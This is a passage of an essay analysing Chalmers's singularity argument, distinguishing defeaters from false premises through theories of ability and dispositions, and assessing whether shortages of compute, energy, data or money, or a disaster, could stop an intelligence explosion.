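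The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the claims that, other things being equal, no tyre blows out and there are no clouds in the sky. Both are correct if "other things being equal" means only that nothing interferes, but wrong if it means "normally". Every cloud has a cause, so one could always say that something interfered with the clear sky, but this doesn't help predict whether the sky will be clear. Similarly, if defeaters turned out to be common, the singularity argument could be sound without helping to predict whether a singularity will happen.

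### What would count against the argument?

The argument is still falsifiable, because some possible observations would count against it. A falsifiable claim can be hard to test if the relevant observations are slow, expensive or difficult to interpret. Premise 1 is hard to test because its deadline is centuries away. Premise 2 is easier to test because "soon after" means within decades, so a researcher might see it fail within one career.

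The clearest evidence against premise 2 would be several decades of keen, well-funded and unhindered research that never got beyond human-level AI. If the gains ran out only after AI+, that would count against premise 3 instead. Two other results would count against steps in the supporting arguments:

- Neuroscientists simulate a human brain in full detail, and the simulation doesn't behave anything like a person. This would count against the emulation argument for premise 1.
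- The method that produced human-level AI stops yielding improvements, however much its developers refine the algorithms or extend the training. This would count against the claim that the method is extendible, on which premise 2 depends.

None of these would strictly refute the argument, since a defender could always suppose some hidden interference, as with Hempel's magnets. But they would make the argument much less credible, and most evidence in science can do no more than that.

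A defender could, however, protect the argument from refutation by reinterpreting it once the results were in. The crudest way would be to conclude from the failure alone that the funders had been half-hearted or that there had been a hidden shortage of money. A defender could also decide that the existing systems had never quite been human-level, so the decades allowed by premise 2 had not begun. Or they could switch to a measure of intelligence on which the gains had not shrunk.

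Any of these replies might be correct in a particular case, but defenders could give them in every case unless they said beforehand how much spending counts as ample, which tests would show that AI has arrived, and how many decades "soon after" allows. Chalmers addresses only the last of these, and loosely. As Lange noted, people can quietly reinterpret even an explicit hypothesis later, though the explicit wording presumably makes this easier to notice.

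Critics can change the standard too, by denying that any machine, however capable, is really intelligent. Chalmers blocks this by stipulating that, for this argument, intelligence is entirely a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave.

### The record since 2010

The years since Chalmers's paper have been a fairly good test of the early part of the argument, because conditions have been favourable. Companies have been eager to build more capable AI, investors have paid for it, and no war or ban has stopped them. If research had stalled anyway, that would have counted against premise 1, but only slightly, because its deadline is so distant.

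AI progress did not stall. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within the next three decades, or by about 2040, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. By late 2026, the strongest AI systems do better than most people, and often better than specialists, at a wide range of intellectual work, including programming and research mathematics. Since Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, there is a good case that AI in his sense has arrived or is close, although its abilities are uneven enough for people to dispute this. If it has arrived, it came sooner than he expected, which favours his argument, and premise 1 would be true even without the "absent defeaters" clause.

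Today's systems, however, came from machine learning, not from brain emulation, the route Chalmers later relied on. Their success therefore supports premise 1 but leaves his main argument for it untested. It more directly supports a step in the case for premise 2. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, and so far developers have repeatedly used it to build better systems.

Premise 2 is still open. Confirming it would take a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and exceptional results in some fields don't establish that one exists. The premise hasn't failed either, because if human-level AI has only just arrived, the decades allowed for the next step have barely started.

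The evidence on premise 3 is thinner. AI systems now write much of the code for their successors and do a growing share of the research behind them, so part of Good's loop is already running. (Chalmers allowed that the process could in principle start from systems below human level.) But spending, computing power and the number of human researchers have also grown. Faster progress is therefore not yet a test of the proportionality thesis, because we can't tell how much of the gain came from more intelligent designers. A test would require a comparison at equal resources, or several generations of systems that AI+ had designed.

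## How can a defeater be told apart from a false premise?

Suppose that a shortage of computer chips prevents superintelligence from ever arriving. If the shortage is a defeater, it doesn't refute the singularity argument. If it means that nobody ever had the capacity to build superintelligence, one of the argument's premises is false. Chalmers concedes that resource limits could be classified either way, but says that this "will not matter much for our purposes".

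What people are able to do often depends on their circumstances, so when something doesn't get done, it can be unclear whether they lacked the ability or the circumstances were unfavourable. Chalmers says so in the footnote where he states his principle that capable people act if they are motivated enough and circumstances are favourable.

### What it takes to have an ability

The footnote resembles the conditional analysis of ability, a philosophical theory on which a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt the theory to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in inverted commas because they don't assume that a model is an agent. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025)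 cites this definition and separates competence (having a capability) from performance (manifesting it successfully).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes two well-known counterexamples to the conditional analysis. In the first, the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of sweets when he has a pathological aversion to the red ones. He would succeed in taking a red one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it. On the conditional analysis he is able to take one, although most people would say he isn't. In the second, which resembles the missed free throw, a good golfer who is able to make an easy putt tries to make it and misses.

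Lehrer's example has a close counterpart in AI. Chalmers's motivational defeaters include an AI+ whose designers made it disinclined to build a successor. If the design made it impossible for the system to want to build one, then it couldn't build one, in the ordinary sense of "couldn't", however skilled it was. So Chalmers must use "capacity" to mean something like skill, which a system can have even if it could never want to use it.

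The golfer's case shows why it is risky to draw conclusions from one failed project. The philosopher Romy Jaster's theory of ability accounts for her case because it requires success only in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which someone intends to act.

Philosophers also distinguish general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player without a racket or a court still has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she is on a court with everything she needs. Chalmers must mean general ability. If having a capacity required having the opportunity to use it, any war or shortage that removed the opportunity would also remove the capacity, and there could be no situational defeaters.

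But general abilities come in degrees. One player can serve in almost any weather, while another can serve only on a perfect court with no wind. A laboratory that could build AI+ if it had all the world's electricity has a general ability of a sort, but this gives little reason to predict that it will build AI+.

### Masks, finks and mimics

Some philosophers treat an ability as a disposition to do something when one tries, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that this approach has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis. The literature on dispositions is still useful here because it describes several ways in which a disposition and the behaviour that normally reveals it can fail to occur together.

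A mask blocks a disposition without removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses the standard example, in which packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking when struck. A treaty against AI+ would be a mask, because inspectors would stop the engineers from using their skills but the engineers would still have them. If the treaty soon lapsed, they could resume where they left off, just as the glass would break as easily as ever once unpacked.

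A fink removes a disposition just when it would otherwise show. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch a live wire and immediately makes the wire dead. Similarly, an AI+ might have a safeguard that erases its knowledge of AI design whenever it starts work on a successor, so it has the capacity until it tries to build one. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), handled such cases by asking what the wire would do if it kept, for long enough, the internal property that makes it live. An AI+ that would build a successor if it kept its knowledge therefore has the capacity now, and the safeguard is a defeater. Chalmers's definition mentions only the use of capacities, but, as with an early nuclear war, he presumably means to include whatever removes a capacity too.

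An object can also mimic a disposition it lacks. A polystyrene dish isn't fragile, but it would break when struck if someone nearby hated the noise and tore the dish apart in response. Similarly, an AI system could mimic the capacity to design its successor if human engineers kept repairing its faulty designs. An observer who saw only the finished successors would wrongly credit the system with that capacity.

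The philosophers Choi and Gundersen say instead that the glass in its packing is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck in the absence of the packing. The general form of this condition is "in the absence of finks, maskers and mimickers", which is very close to "absent defeaters". But if Chalmers adopted their view, he would lose a distinction he needs. If two laboratories are identical but one is in a country that has signed a treaty against AI+, Chalmers needs to say that both have the capacity to build AI+ and that one is unable to use it. On Choi and Gundersen's view, only the unrestricted laboratory has the plain capacity. What Chalmers needs fits what the philosopher Vihvelin calls narrow abilities, which identical systems always share because they depend only on a system's internal make-up.

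### A working test

These examples suggest asking whether a system, with the knowledge and skill it already has, would build a successor within the time the premise allows if it wanted to and circumstances were normal. Normal circumstances here mean peace, permission and ordinary supplies of money, energy and chips. If it would, whatever actually stops it is a defeater. If not, it lacks the capacity and the premise is false.

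The imagined help in this test must not include know-how, since almost any competent firm could build AI+ from complete instructions. The system must also get more than one attempt, because it can fail once at something it is able to do, as in the case of the missed putt.

The distinction is weak because it depends on what counts as "normal". In his formal version of the argument, Chalmers writes G for the level of a self-amplifying capacity and G′(x) for the highest G of any system that x has the capacity to create. Suppose that people score 100 on G and can create a system that scores 110. For growth to stay proportional, that system must be able to create one that scores at least 121. Suppose it could reach 121 with ten million chips, but only 112 with the one million that exist. If having ten million chips counts as normal, its G′ is 121, proportionality holds at this step, and the shortage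 is a defeater. If only the existing chips count, its G′ is 112 and proportionality fails.

The definition of G′ doesn't settle which number of chips to use. A reasonable rule would be to count as normal whatever number the world could supply within the stated period if people gave the project priority. A temporary shortage would then be a defeater, but if the project needed more chips than the world could ever make, the capacity would never have existed.

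The distinction also depends on where the system ends and its circumstances begin. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its parameters and architecture. They treat the hardware it runs on and the software around it as background, though they regard such choices as largely conventional. On their convention, a lack of chips belongs to the circumstances. But if the system is a company and its data centres, a fire that destroys the data centres destroys part of the system.

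With the suggested rule for what is normal, the test gives these results:

| Case | With motivation and normal circumstances | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Each generation still gains less than the last | False premise |
| Chip shortage after an earthquake wrecks the main factories | The designers build the successor | Defeater |
| Successor needs more chips than the world could make | The designers fail | False premise |
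| Treaty | The designers build the successor | Defeater |
| Project that no single actor can afford | A firm fails alone, but several governments together succeed | Depends on whose capacity counts |
| Failure to coordinate | The partners would succeed together, but never agree terms | Defeater, if a group can have a capacity |

### Whose capacity?

The last two rows depend on an ambiguity in "we". Chalmers's emulation argument has the premise that "we" will have the capacity to emulate the brain, and his formal argument begins with "us" as the first creators. Saying that "we" can do something could mean that at least one person, firm or government could do it alone, or only that people could do it if they all worked together.

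The collective reading makes the premises easier to believe, since humanity as a whole can do anything that one of its members can do, and more. But it also allows many more defeaters, because every failure to cooperate stops a capable group from using its capacity. The premises are stronger on the individual reading, and failures to cooperate matter less. Suppose AI+ would cost ten times what any one actor could raise. Premise 2 is then false on the individual reading. On the collective reading, the expense doesn't make it false, and the failure to share the cost is a defeater.

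It is unclear whether a group of rivals can have a capacity that they could never agree to use. Suppose that three firms each hold a third of the know-how needed for AI+ and all want AI+, but don't trust one another enough to share what they know. Like Lehrer with his red sweets, they would succeed if they tried, but they can't bring themselves to try. Chalmers treats a system that can't want a successor as still having the capacity to create one, so it would be consistent to say that the three firms have the capacity too and to count their distrust as a defeater.

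The two readings also differ on how many actors must be unwilling for the project to stop. If one actor can build AI+ alone, every capable actor must be disinclined. If the project needs several partners, one refusal is enough when nobody can replace the partner who refuses. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, argues that a ban on research into more capable AI would need worldwide agreement, because AI development is a race and rivals would continue if one party stopped. This assumes that the rivals can continue without that party, which may be false if the project is very expensive. If costs fall, many actors can each become able to do what only a group could do before.

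### Thorstad's case against the premises

So far the examples of false premises have been hypothetical. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind a singularity really are implausible. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. What he doubts is that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough, so his main target is the step from AI+ to AI++. He gives five reasons:

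1. Sustained, very rapid growth is an extraordinary claim, so it starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
3. A single bottleneck, in software or in the building of factories, can hold up the whole process.
4. Growth eventually runs into finite resources and the laws of physics.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

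Some versions of the claim are more extraordinary than others. Many authors have in mind hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity in a finite time, but Chalmers's argument requires much less. The 49 gains of 10 per cent in the earlier example would fit his "within decades" even at one gain a year. Thorstad calculates that at 2 per cent a year, however, even a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Rapid growth also often levels off. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026.

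Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research. By the 2000s, the figure was less than one. He argues that AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

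That seems right, but it doesn't show that proportionality fails. The drug figures measure what a fixed amount of effort produces, whereas in Chalmers's series the designers also improve. The gains shrink only if the problems get harder faster than the designers get better at solving them. Thorstad replies, in effect, that even a mild decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many generations. But the designers' improvements compound too, and the drug figures don't show which effect would be larger.

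Thorstad's criticism of the comparison between Turing and an average person is harder to answer. He objects that it is a single example from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries, and that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design things. Thorstad says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

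Chalmers could avoid this last problem by talking only about design ability. He would then have to show that Turing's advantage in that ability was small, but Turing's achievement suggests it was large. These points remove the evidence for the proportionality thesis without showing that the thesis is false. Thorstad doesn't need to show that it is false, because he holds that the burden of proof lies with those who believe in a singularity.

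His fourth reason mixes obstacles that Chalmers would separate. Its physical constraints include the energy that circuits use, the cost of new chip factories, and transistors that are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers similarly observes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of resources such as energy, but he classes this as a situational defeater. By the working test, both are partly right. If the only problem is that nobody will pay for a factory, the designers would succeed if they had the money, so the lack of money is a defeater. If further progress required smaller transistors than physics allows, money would not help, and a premise would be false.

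Thorstad does not need to tell defeaters from false premises, because the hypothesis he attacks has no "absent defeaters" clause. The hypothesis is that rapid growth will happen, so anything that would stop the growth counts against it. His strongest reasons against Chalmers's conclusion, which has the clause, are those that would still apply if money and energy were plentiful, chiefly the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the slow growth of intelligence relative to computing power.

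### When the classification matters

Cappelen and colleagues make a similar distinction in their account of how humanity might survive AI. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, and in a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research that would make it so. They admit that there is no sharp boundary between the two, because science depends on investment, talent and suitable norms as well as facts about algorithms. They say that a stall caused by lack of funding and the research community's norms could count as either kind of plateau, and they leave the choice to the reader.

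This is reasonable if the aim is only to estimate whether extremely powerful AI will arrive, since either kind of plateau prevents it. Chalmers's similar remark about resource limits is harder to accept, because his conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". If having enough chips and energy is part of the capacity, he has to argue that there will be enough before he can assert his premises, whereas if it is part of the circumstances, he can leave the question to that clause. The classification matters to his argument unless resources turn out to be ample.

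The distinction also affects who has to argue for what. Thorstad expects believers in a singularity to show that growth will continue. Cappelen and colleagues expect people who doubt that AI is a serious threat to explain what will stop it from becoming extremely powerful, or from destroying humanity if it does. For Chalmers, the burden of proof depends on the kind of obstacle, which is why he had to answer McDermott but could set aside the disasters Prinz raised.

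A defeater can also hide the evidence that a premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that humanity bans research into powerful AI without knowing that scientific barriers would have made the research fail anyway. By the working test, a premise is false in this case, because the research would fail even without the ban. But nobody can run the experiment that would reveal this while the ban lasts, so a defender of the singularity argument could wrongly blame the ban for centuries.

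Unclear classification can also lead people to count one obstacle twice. Suppose that only a permanent loss of funding could stop AI, and that it has a 10 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who enters it as both a technical and a social barrier, and treats the two entries as independent, will put the chance that nothing stops AI at 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, when it is 90 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this by estimating the chance of each kind of obstacle on the supposition that the earlier kinds on their list have not stopped AI. If the forecaster counts the loss of funding as a technical barrier, and then supposes that no technical barrier arises, there is no social barrier left to count. The answer is 90 per cent whichever way the loss of funding is classified.

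## Could shortages of energy, chips, data or money stop an intelligence explosion?

Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+ and thinks something similar is true of money and other social resources, but he gives no figures.

How soon energy runs short depends on how much more power each generation needs than the one before. Suppose the first AI+ runs on one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and superintelligence takes another 49 generations, as in the earlier example of 10 per cent gains. If each generation needs 10 per cent more power, the final one needs about 107 gigawatts, which a large country could supply. If the power needed doubles with each generation, the final one needs about three million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

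A shortage might only delay superintelligence, or it might set a ceiling on machine intelligence. A ceiling above AI++ would end the explosion too late to prevent superintelligence. Chalmers's forecast would fail only if the ceiling were below AI++ or the delay lasted centuries, whether or not the shortage counts as a defeater.

### Sandberg's list

The futurist Anders Sandberg drew up an early list of possible limits after attending a workshop where people disagreed about how fast AI systems could improve themselves. He asked an email list what would most limit the speed and suggested seven candidates: economic growth, the availability of investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware supply relative to demand, bandwidth, and signal delays due to the speed of light.

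In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel replied that none of these shortages was likely to be a serious obstacle. They assumed that someone had already built a system good enough to work in an AI laboratory. They argued that once such a system existed, companies and governments would pay to develop it even in a stagnant economy like Japan's, and that rivalry between countries could produce an effort like the Apollo programme.

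They were less sure about experiments. Some may be impossible to speed up, but it is hard to know in advance which ones. A clever enough researcher who seems to need to wait for a silicon crystal to grow might learn the same thing from a much smaller, quicker experiment. Hardware also worried them a little. If the first system needed a supercomputer, the world could perhaps build hundreds more with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years.

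Loosemore and Goertzel counted even a century-long climb as an explosion of sorts, which makes their claim much easier to defend. They have been right about investment so far. They described funding for general AI in 2011 as noticeably weak, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that by 2026 AI companies were deploying more capital, relative to the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

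### The slowest tenth

Suppose AI can speed up nine tenths of the work of developing a new system without limit, but can't speed up the rest. A project that used to take ten months will still take at least one, so development becomes at most ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If p is nine tenths, making that share ten times faster makes the whole 5.3 times faster, and making it a hundred times faster makes the whole 9.2 times faster.

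Training runs could slow an intelligence explosion, since Chan and colleagues note that they can take three months or more. If every generation needed a three-month run and all the other work took no time, 49 generations would take a little over twelve years. That is too slow for an explosion within months, but well within the decades that Chalmers allows. This bottleneck would delay superintelligence without limiting how intelligent the machines eventually become.

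The slow part may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a model in which each 1 per cent rise in the level of technology cuts the share of research tasks that only humans can do by a fixed percentage. If the slow part falls from a tenth of the work to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up rises from ten times to a hundred. Developers can also keep improving a system after its main training run, and more efficient training would shorten the run. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

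### Can more thinking replace more computing power?

Economists have a more flexible version of the bottleneck argument. AI research needs labour, meaning the thinking that people or AI systems do, and computing power ("compute") for experiments. With more labour, a laboratory can design its experiments more carefully and waste fewer of them. But it still needs compute to test its ideas, however good they are.

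The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. Here it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements if it is below 1, and the scarce input then limits output.

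For example, if labour and compute have equal weight and both start at 1, research effort also starts at 1. Suppose AI then multiplies labour by L while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort becomes 2L / (1 + L), which never exceeds 2. With an elasticity of 2, it becomes (½ + ½√L)², which has no upper limit.

| Labour multiplied by | Research effort, elasticity 0.5 | Research effort, elasticity 1 | Research effort, elasticity 2 |
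|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

The example of the slowest tenth also has an elasticity of 0.5, but the fixed input has a weight of one tenth instead of a half, so the limit is 10 times the starting effort instead of 2. Any elasticity below 1 implies such a limit, but the limit can be high. With equal weights, it is 16 times the starting effort at an elasticity of 0.8, and 512 times at 0.9. An elasticity slightly below 1 might therefore make little practical difference for a long time.

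In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider a case where AI systems can fully replace human researchers but the stock of chips stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is above 1, an explosion occurs as long as the growing AI workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If it is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next proportional improvement easier. They find this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

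They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible estimates. When they measured research compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a laboratory could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that the price of one full-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

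We can't tell from the data which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments, and they admit it could make their second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. The elasticities would change if the ratio varied over time, but not if it were constant at some other value. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote that later paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

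Whether a chip shortage would stop an intelligence explosion depends largely on whether small experiments are informative about large models. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand of them with the computing power of one full-size experiment. A fixed reduction like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. But AI researchers that kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments could keep learning more from the same chips.

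### How strong is the feedback loop?

Other economists have asked whether AI progress would accelerate if compute were not a bottleneck. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated the returns to research effort in three areas of AI. Returns above 1 mean acceleration, and Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. But in two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range includes values well below 1. The estimates are also probably too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. They come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers.

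Taking the average of these estimates at face value, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, a hundredfold improvement takes about 16 months. If a shortage of compute instead keeps total research effort constant, the same equation implies that software improves by almost the same absolute amount each year, and a hundredfold improvement takes about 38 years. Better software isn't the same as greater intelligence, so neither figure is an estimate of when AI++ would arrive. But the comparison suggests that a compute bottleneck could prevent anything worth calling an explosion and still allow superintelligence within centuries.

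According to Cunningham and colleagues, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought that algorithmic progress does not accelerate on its own, so any acceleration needs some further feedback, such as AI systems doing the research. Davidson and three co-authors later found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks stayed hard to automate. Nobody yet has good data on which tasks those would be.

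Cunningham and colleagues tried to check whether a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Over 16 points, that would make research more than nine times as productive. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them about four times as productive after a rise of 16 points, which is 9 per cent a point if spread evenly. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is too high. They concluded that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but was getting stronger.

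### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that seem hard to reconcile with a tight bottleneck. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and the model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

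If laboratories were already running out of usable data or compute, loss should have been falling more slowly. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that more efficient use of compute, and not just more of it, accounts for a large part of the acceleration in AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, gives a more mundane explanation. According to this post, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used computing power that was already available.

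If that explanation is right, loss should fall more slowly again once the spare compute is in use. If the other is right, loss should keep falling steeply even if the next models use little more compute than the last. Less than a year of data isn't enough to tell which is right. Loss also covers only part of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. So the data are fairly good evidence that no shortage had halted pretraining by late 2026, but weak evidence about the next ten years.

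### Energy and chips

In late 2026, AI developers have trouble getting enough grid connections, advanced chip packaging and memory, and local opposition is delaying some data centres. But supply is still growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both trends continued, the share of the world's AI chips needed for the largest training runs would rise by a fifth to a half every year. This can't go on for long, so training runs will probably have to grow more slowly.

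These shortages look likely to delay an intelligence explosion rather than stop it. Companies can build power lines, power stations and chip-packaging plants within years, and Chalmers allows decades for each step after the first AI. It is harder to keep improving the chips themselves. Thorstad notes that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace of improvement only by spending far more. But even if individual chips stopped improving, companies could make more of them.

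Existing hardware could already run a very large artificial workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) each day, and that an AI system uses about half a million to do a researcher's daily work. On these figures, the existing chips could run 20 million artificial researchers, or somewhere between 2 million and 200 million given the uncertainty. This assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. If the estimate is roughly right, compute for experiments is likely to run short before compute to run the researchers themselves.

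A fixed stock of chips could still put a ceiling on capability, because some algorithms are only useful on large computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the ceiling with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals compute multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms or compute, whichever is smaller. If compute is 10, capability can't exceed 100, however good the algorithms become. Multiplying compute by 10 raises this ceiling 100-fold.

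So an explosion driven by software alone could stop below AI++. It would then need more chips, and this ceiling would only delay it unless the world stopped building them. A permanent ceiling would have to come from physics. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which means a gigawatt could power fifty million brains. This is some evidence that energy doesn't impose a permanent ceiling near the human level. It doesn't prove that AI++ could run on an affordable amount of power, but today's systems are far less efficient than physics allows, and any energy ceiling is more likely to lie above AI++ than below it.

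### Data

Language models learned mostly from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Examples written by human experts may not help much, since it is hard to demonstrate a skill that no human has.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly escaped this problem by letting models learn from their own successful attempts. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds. AI research has some of the same advantage, because an AI system can change a training method and test whether the change helped. Feedback is much slower and more expensive in biology, where a useful answer may require months of work with living cells.

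Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues report an argument that data won't become a bottleneck, because most algorithmic progress lets models make do with less of it. They also report an argument that most algorithmic progress was progress in the data themselves, such as better filtering of training text. Filtering probably gives a gain only once, but designing new tasks for models to practise on may keep giving gains, particularly if AI systems can do the designing.

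A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it. AI systems might become very good at improving AI while improving much more slowly at medicine or politics. Chalmers would call this a correlation obstacle, because explosive growth in one ability would not produce similar growth in the others. AI++ could then arrive much later than the explosion in programming ability. Experiments and everyday use keep producing new data, so a data shortage also looks like a delay, although it could be a long one for abilities that AI systems can learn only through slow experience.

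### Money

Money is the least secure of the four supplies in the short run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but the leading laboratories fund most of their spending with outside investment. This creates a second feedback loop, in which better AI attracts more investment, which buys more chips, which are used to build better AI. The loop can also run in reverse. If investors came to expect lower profits, they would invest less, laboratories could buy fewer chips, and progress would slow, which might then confirm the lower expectations. AI companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026.

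Even without a crash, spending on AI can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. If investment in AI began at 1 per cent of world output and doubled every year while the economy barely grew, it would exceed world output within seven years. Long before then, AI would have to make the economy grow much faster, or investment would have to slow down.

But the chips, power stations and published research would survive a slowdown in investment, and AI would keep getting cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a system that costs $10 billion to train today would cost about $40 million in five years, even if the price of compute stayed the same. The fall would be slower in a slump, because laboratories would employ fewer researchers, but many more companies would gradually be able to afford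 a project that only a handful can afford now. Loosemore and Goertzel similarly argued in 2011 that a permanent lack of investment was too unstable to be believable. A financial crash could easily delay AI+ by several years, and perhaps by a decade or two. But a lack of money could prevent superintelligence for centuries only if no later recovery provided enough to try again, even as the price of trying kept falling.

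## Could a disaster, including one caused by AI, stop it?

A financial crash leaves the chip factories standing, whereas a nuclear war might destroy them and kill the people who know how to run them. But Chalmers's limit of centuries leaves room for a very long interruption. Suppose the limit is 300 years, and superintelligence would arrive in 60 years if nothing went wrong. A war that set research back by a century would only delay it to year 160. To be a defeater, the war would have to set research back by more than 240 years or leave nobody able to resume the work.

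The individual steps have shorter time limits. If the war came just after the first human-level AI and delayed progress by a century, AI+ would not arrive within the decades that premise 2 allows. The war would be a defeater for that step, so the delay would not make the premise false, and superintelligence could still arrive within the 300 years.

### How long would recovery take?

The worst collapse short of extinction would return people to hunting and gathering. Jehn (2024) estimates that they would then need about 5,000 years to get back to today's level, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This is the sum of three stages:

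- Getting from hunting and gathering to early farming takes roughly 2,000 years, judging by archaeological evidence from the Near East and by how long prehistoric populations took to recover from their worst declines.
- Getting from there to a complex pre-industrial society takes about 2,500 years, the typical period of growth in 23 regional histories.
- Industrialising takes about 500 years, counting from around 1500, when the share of workers in agriculture began to fall.

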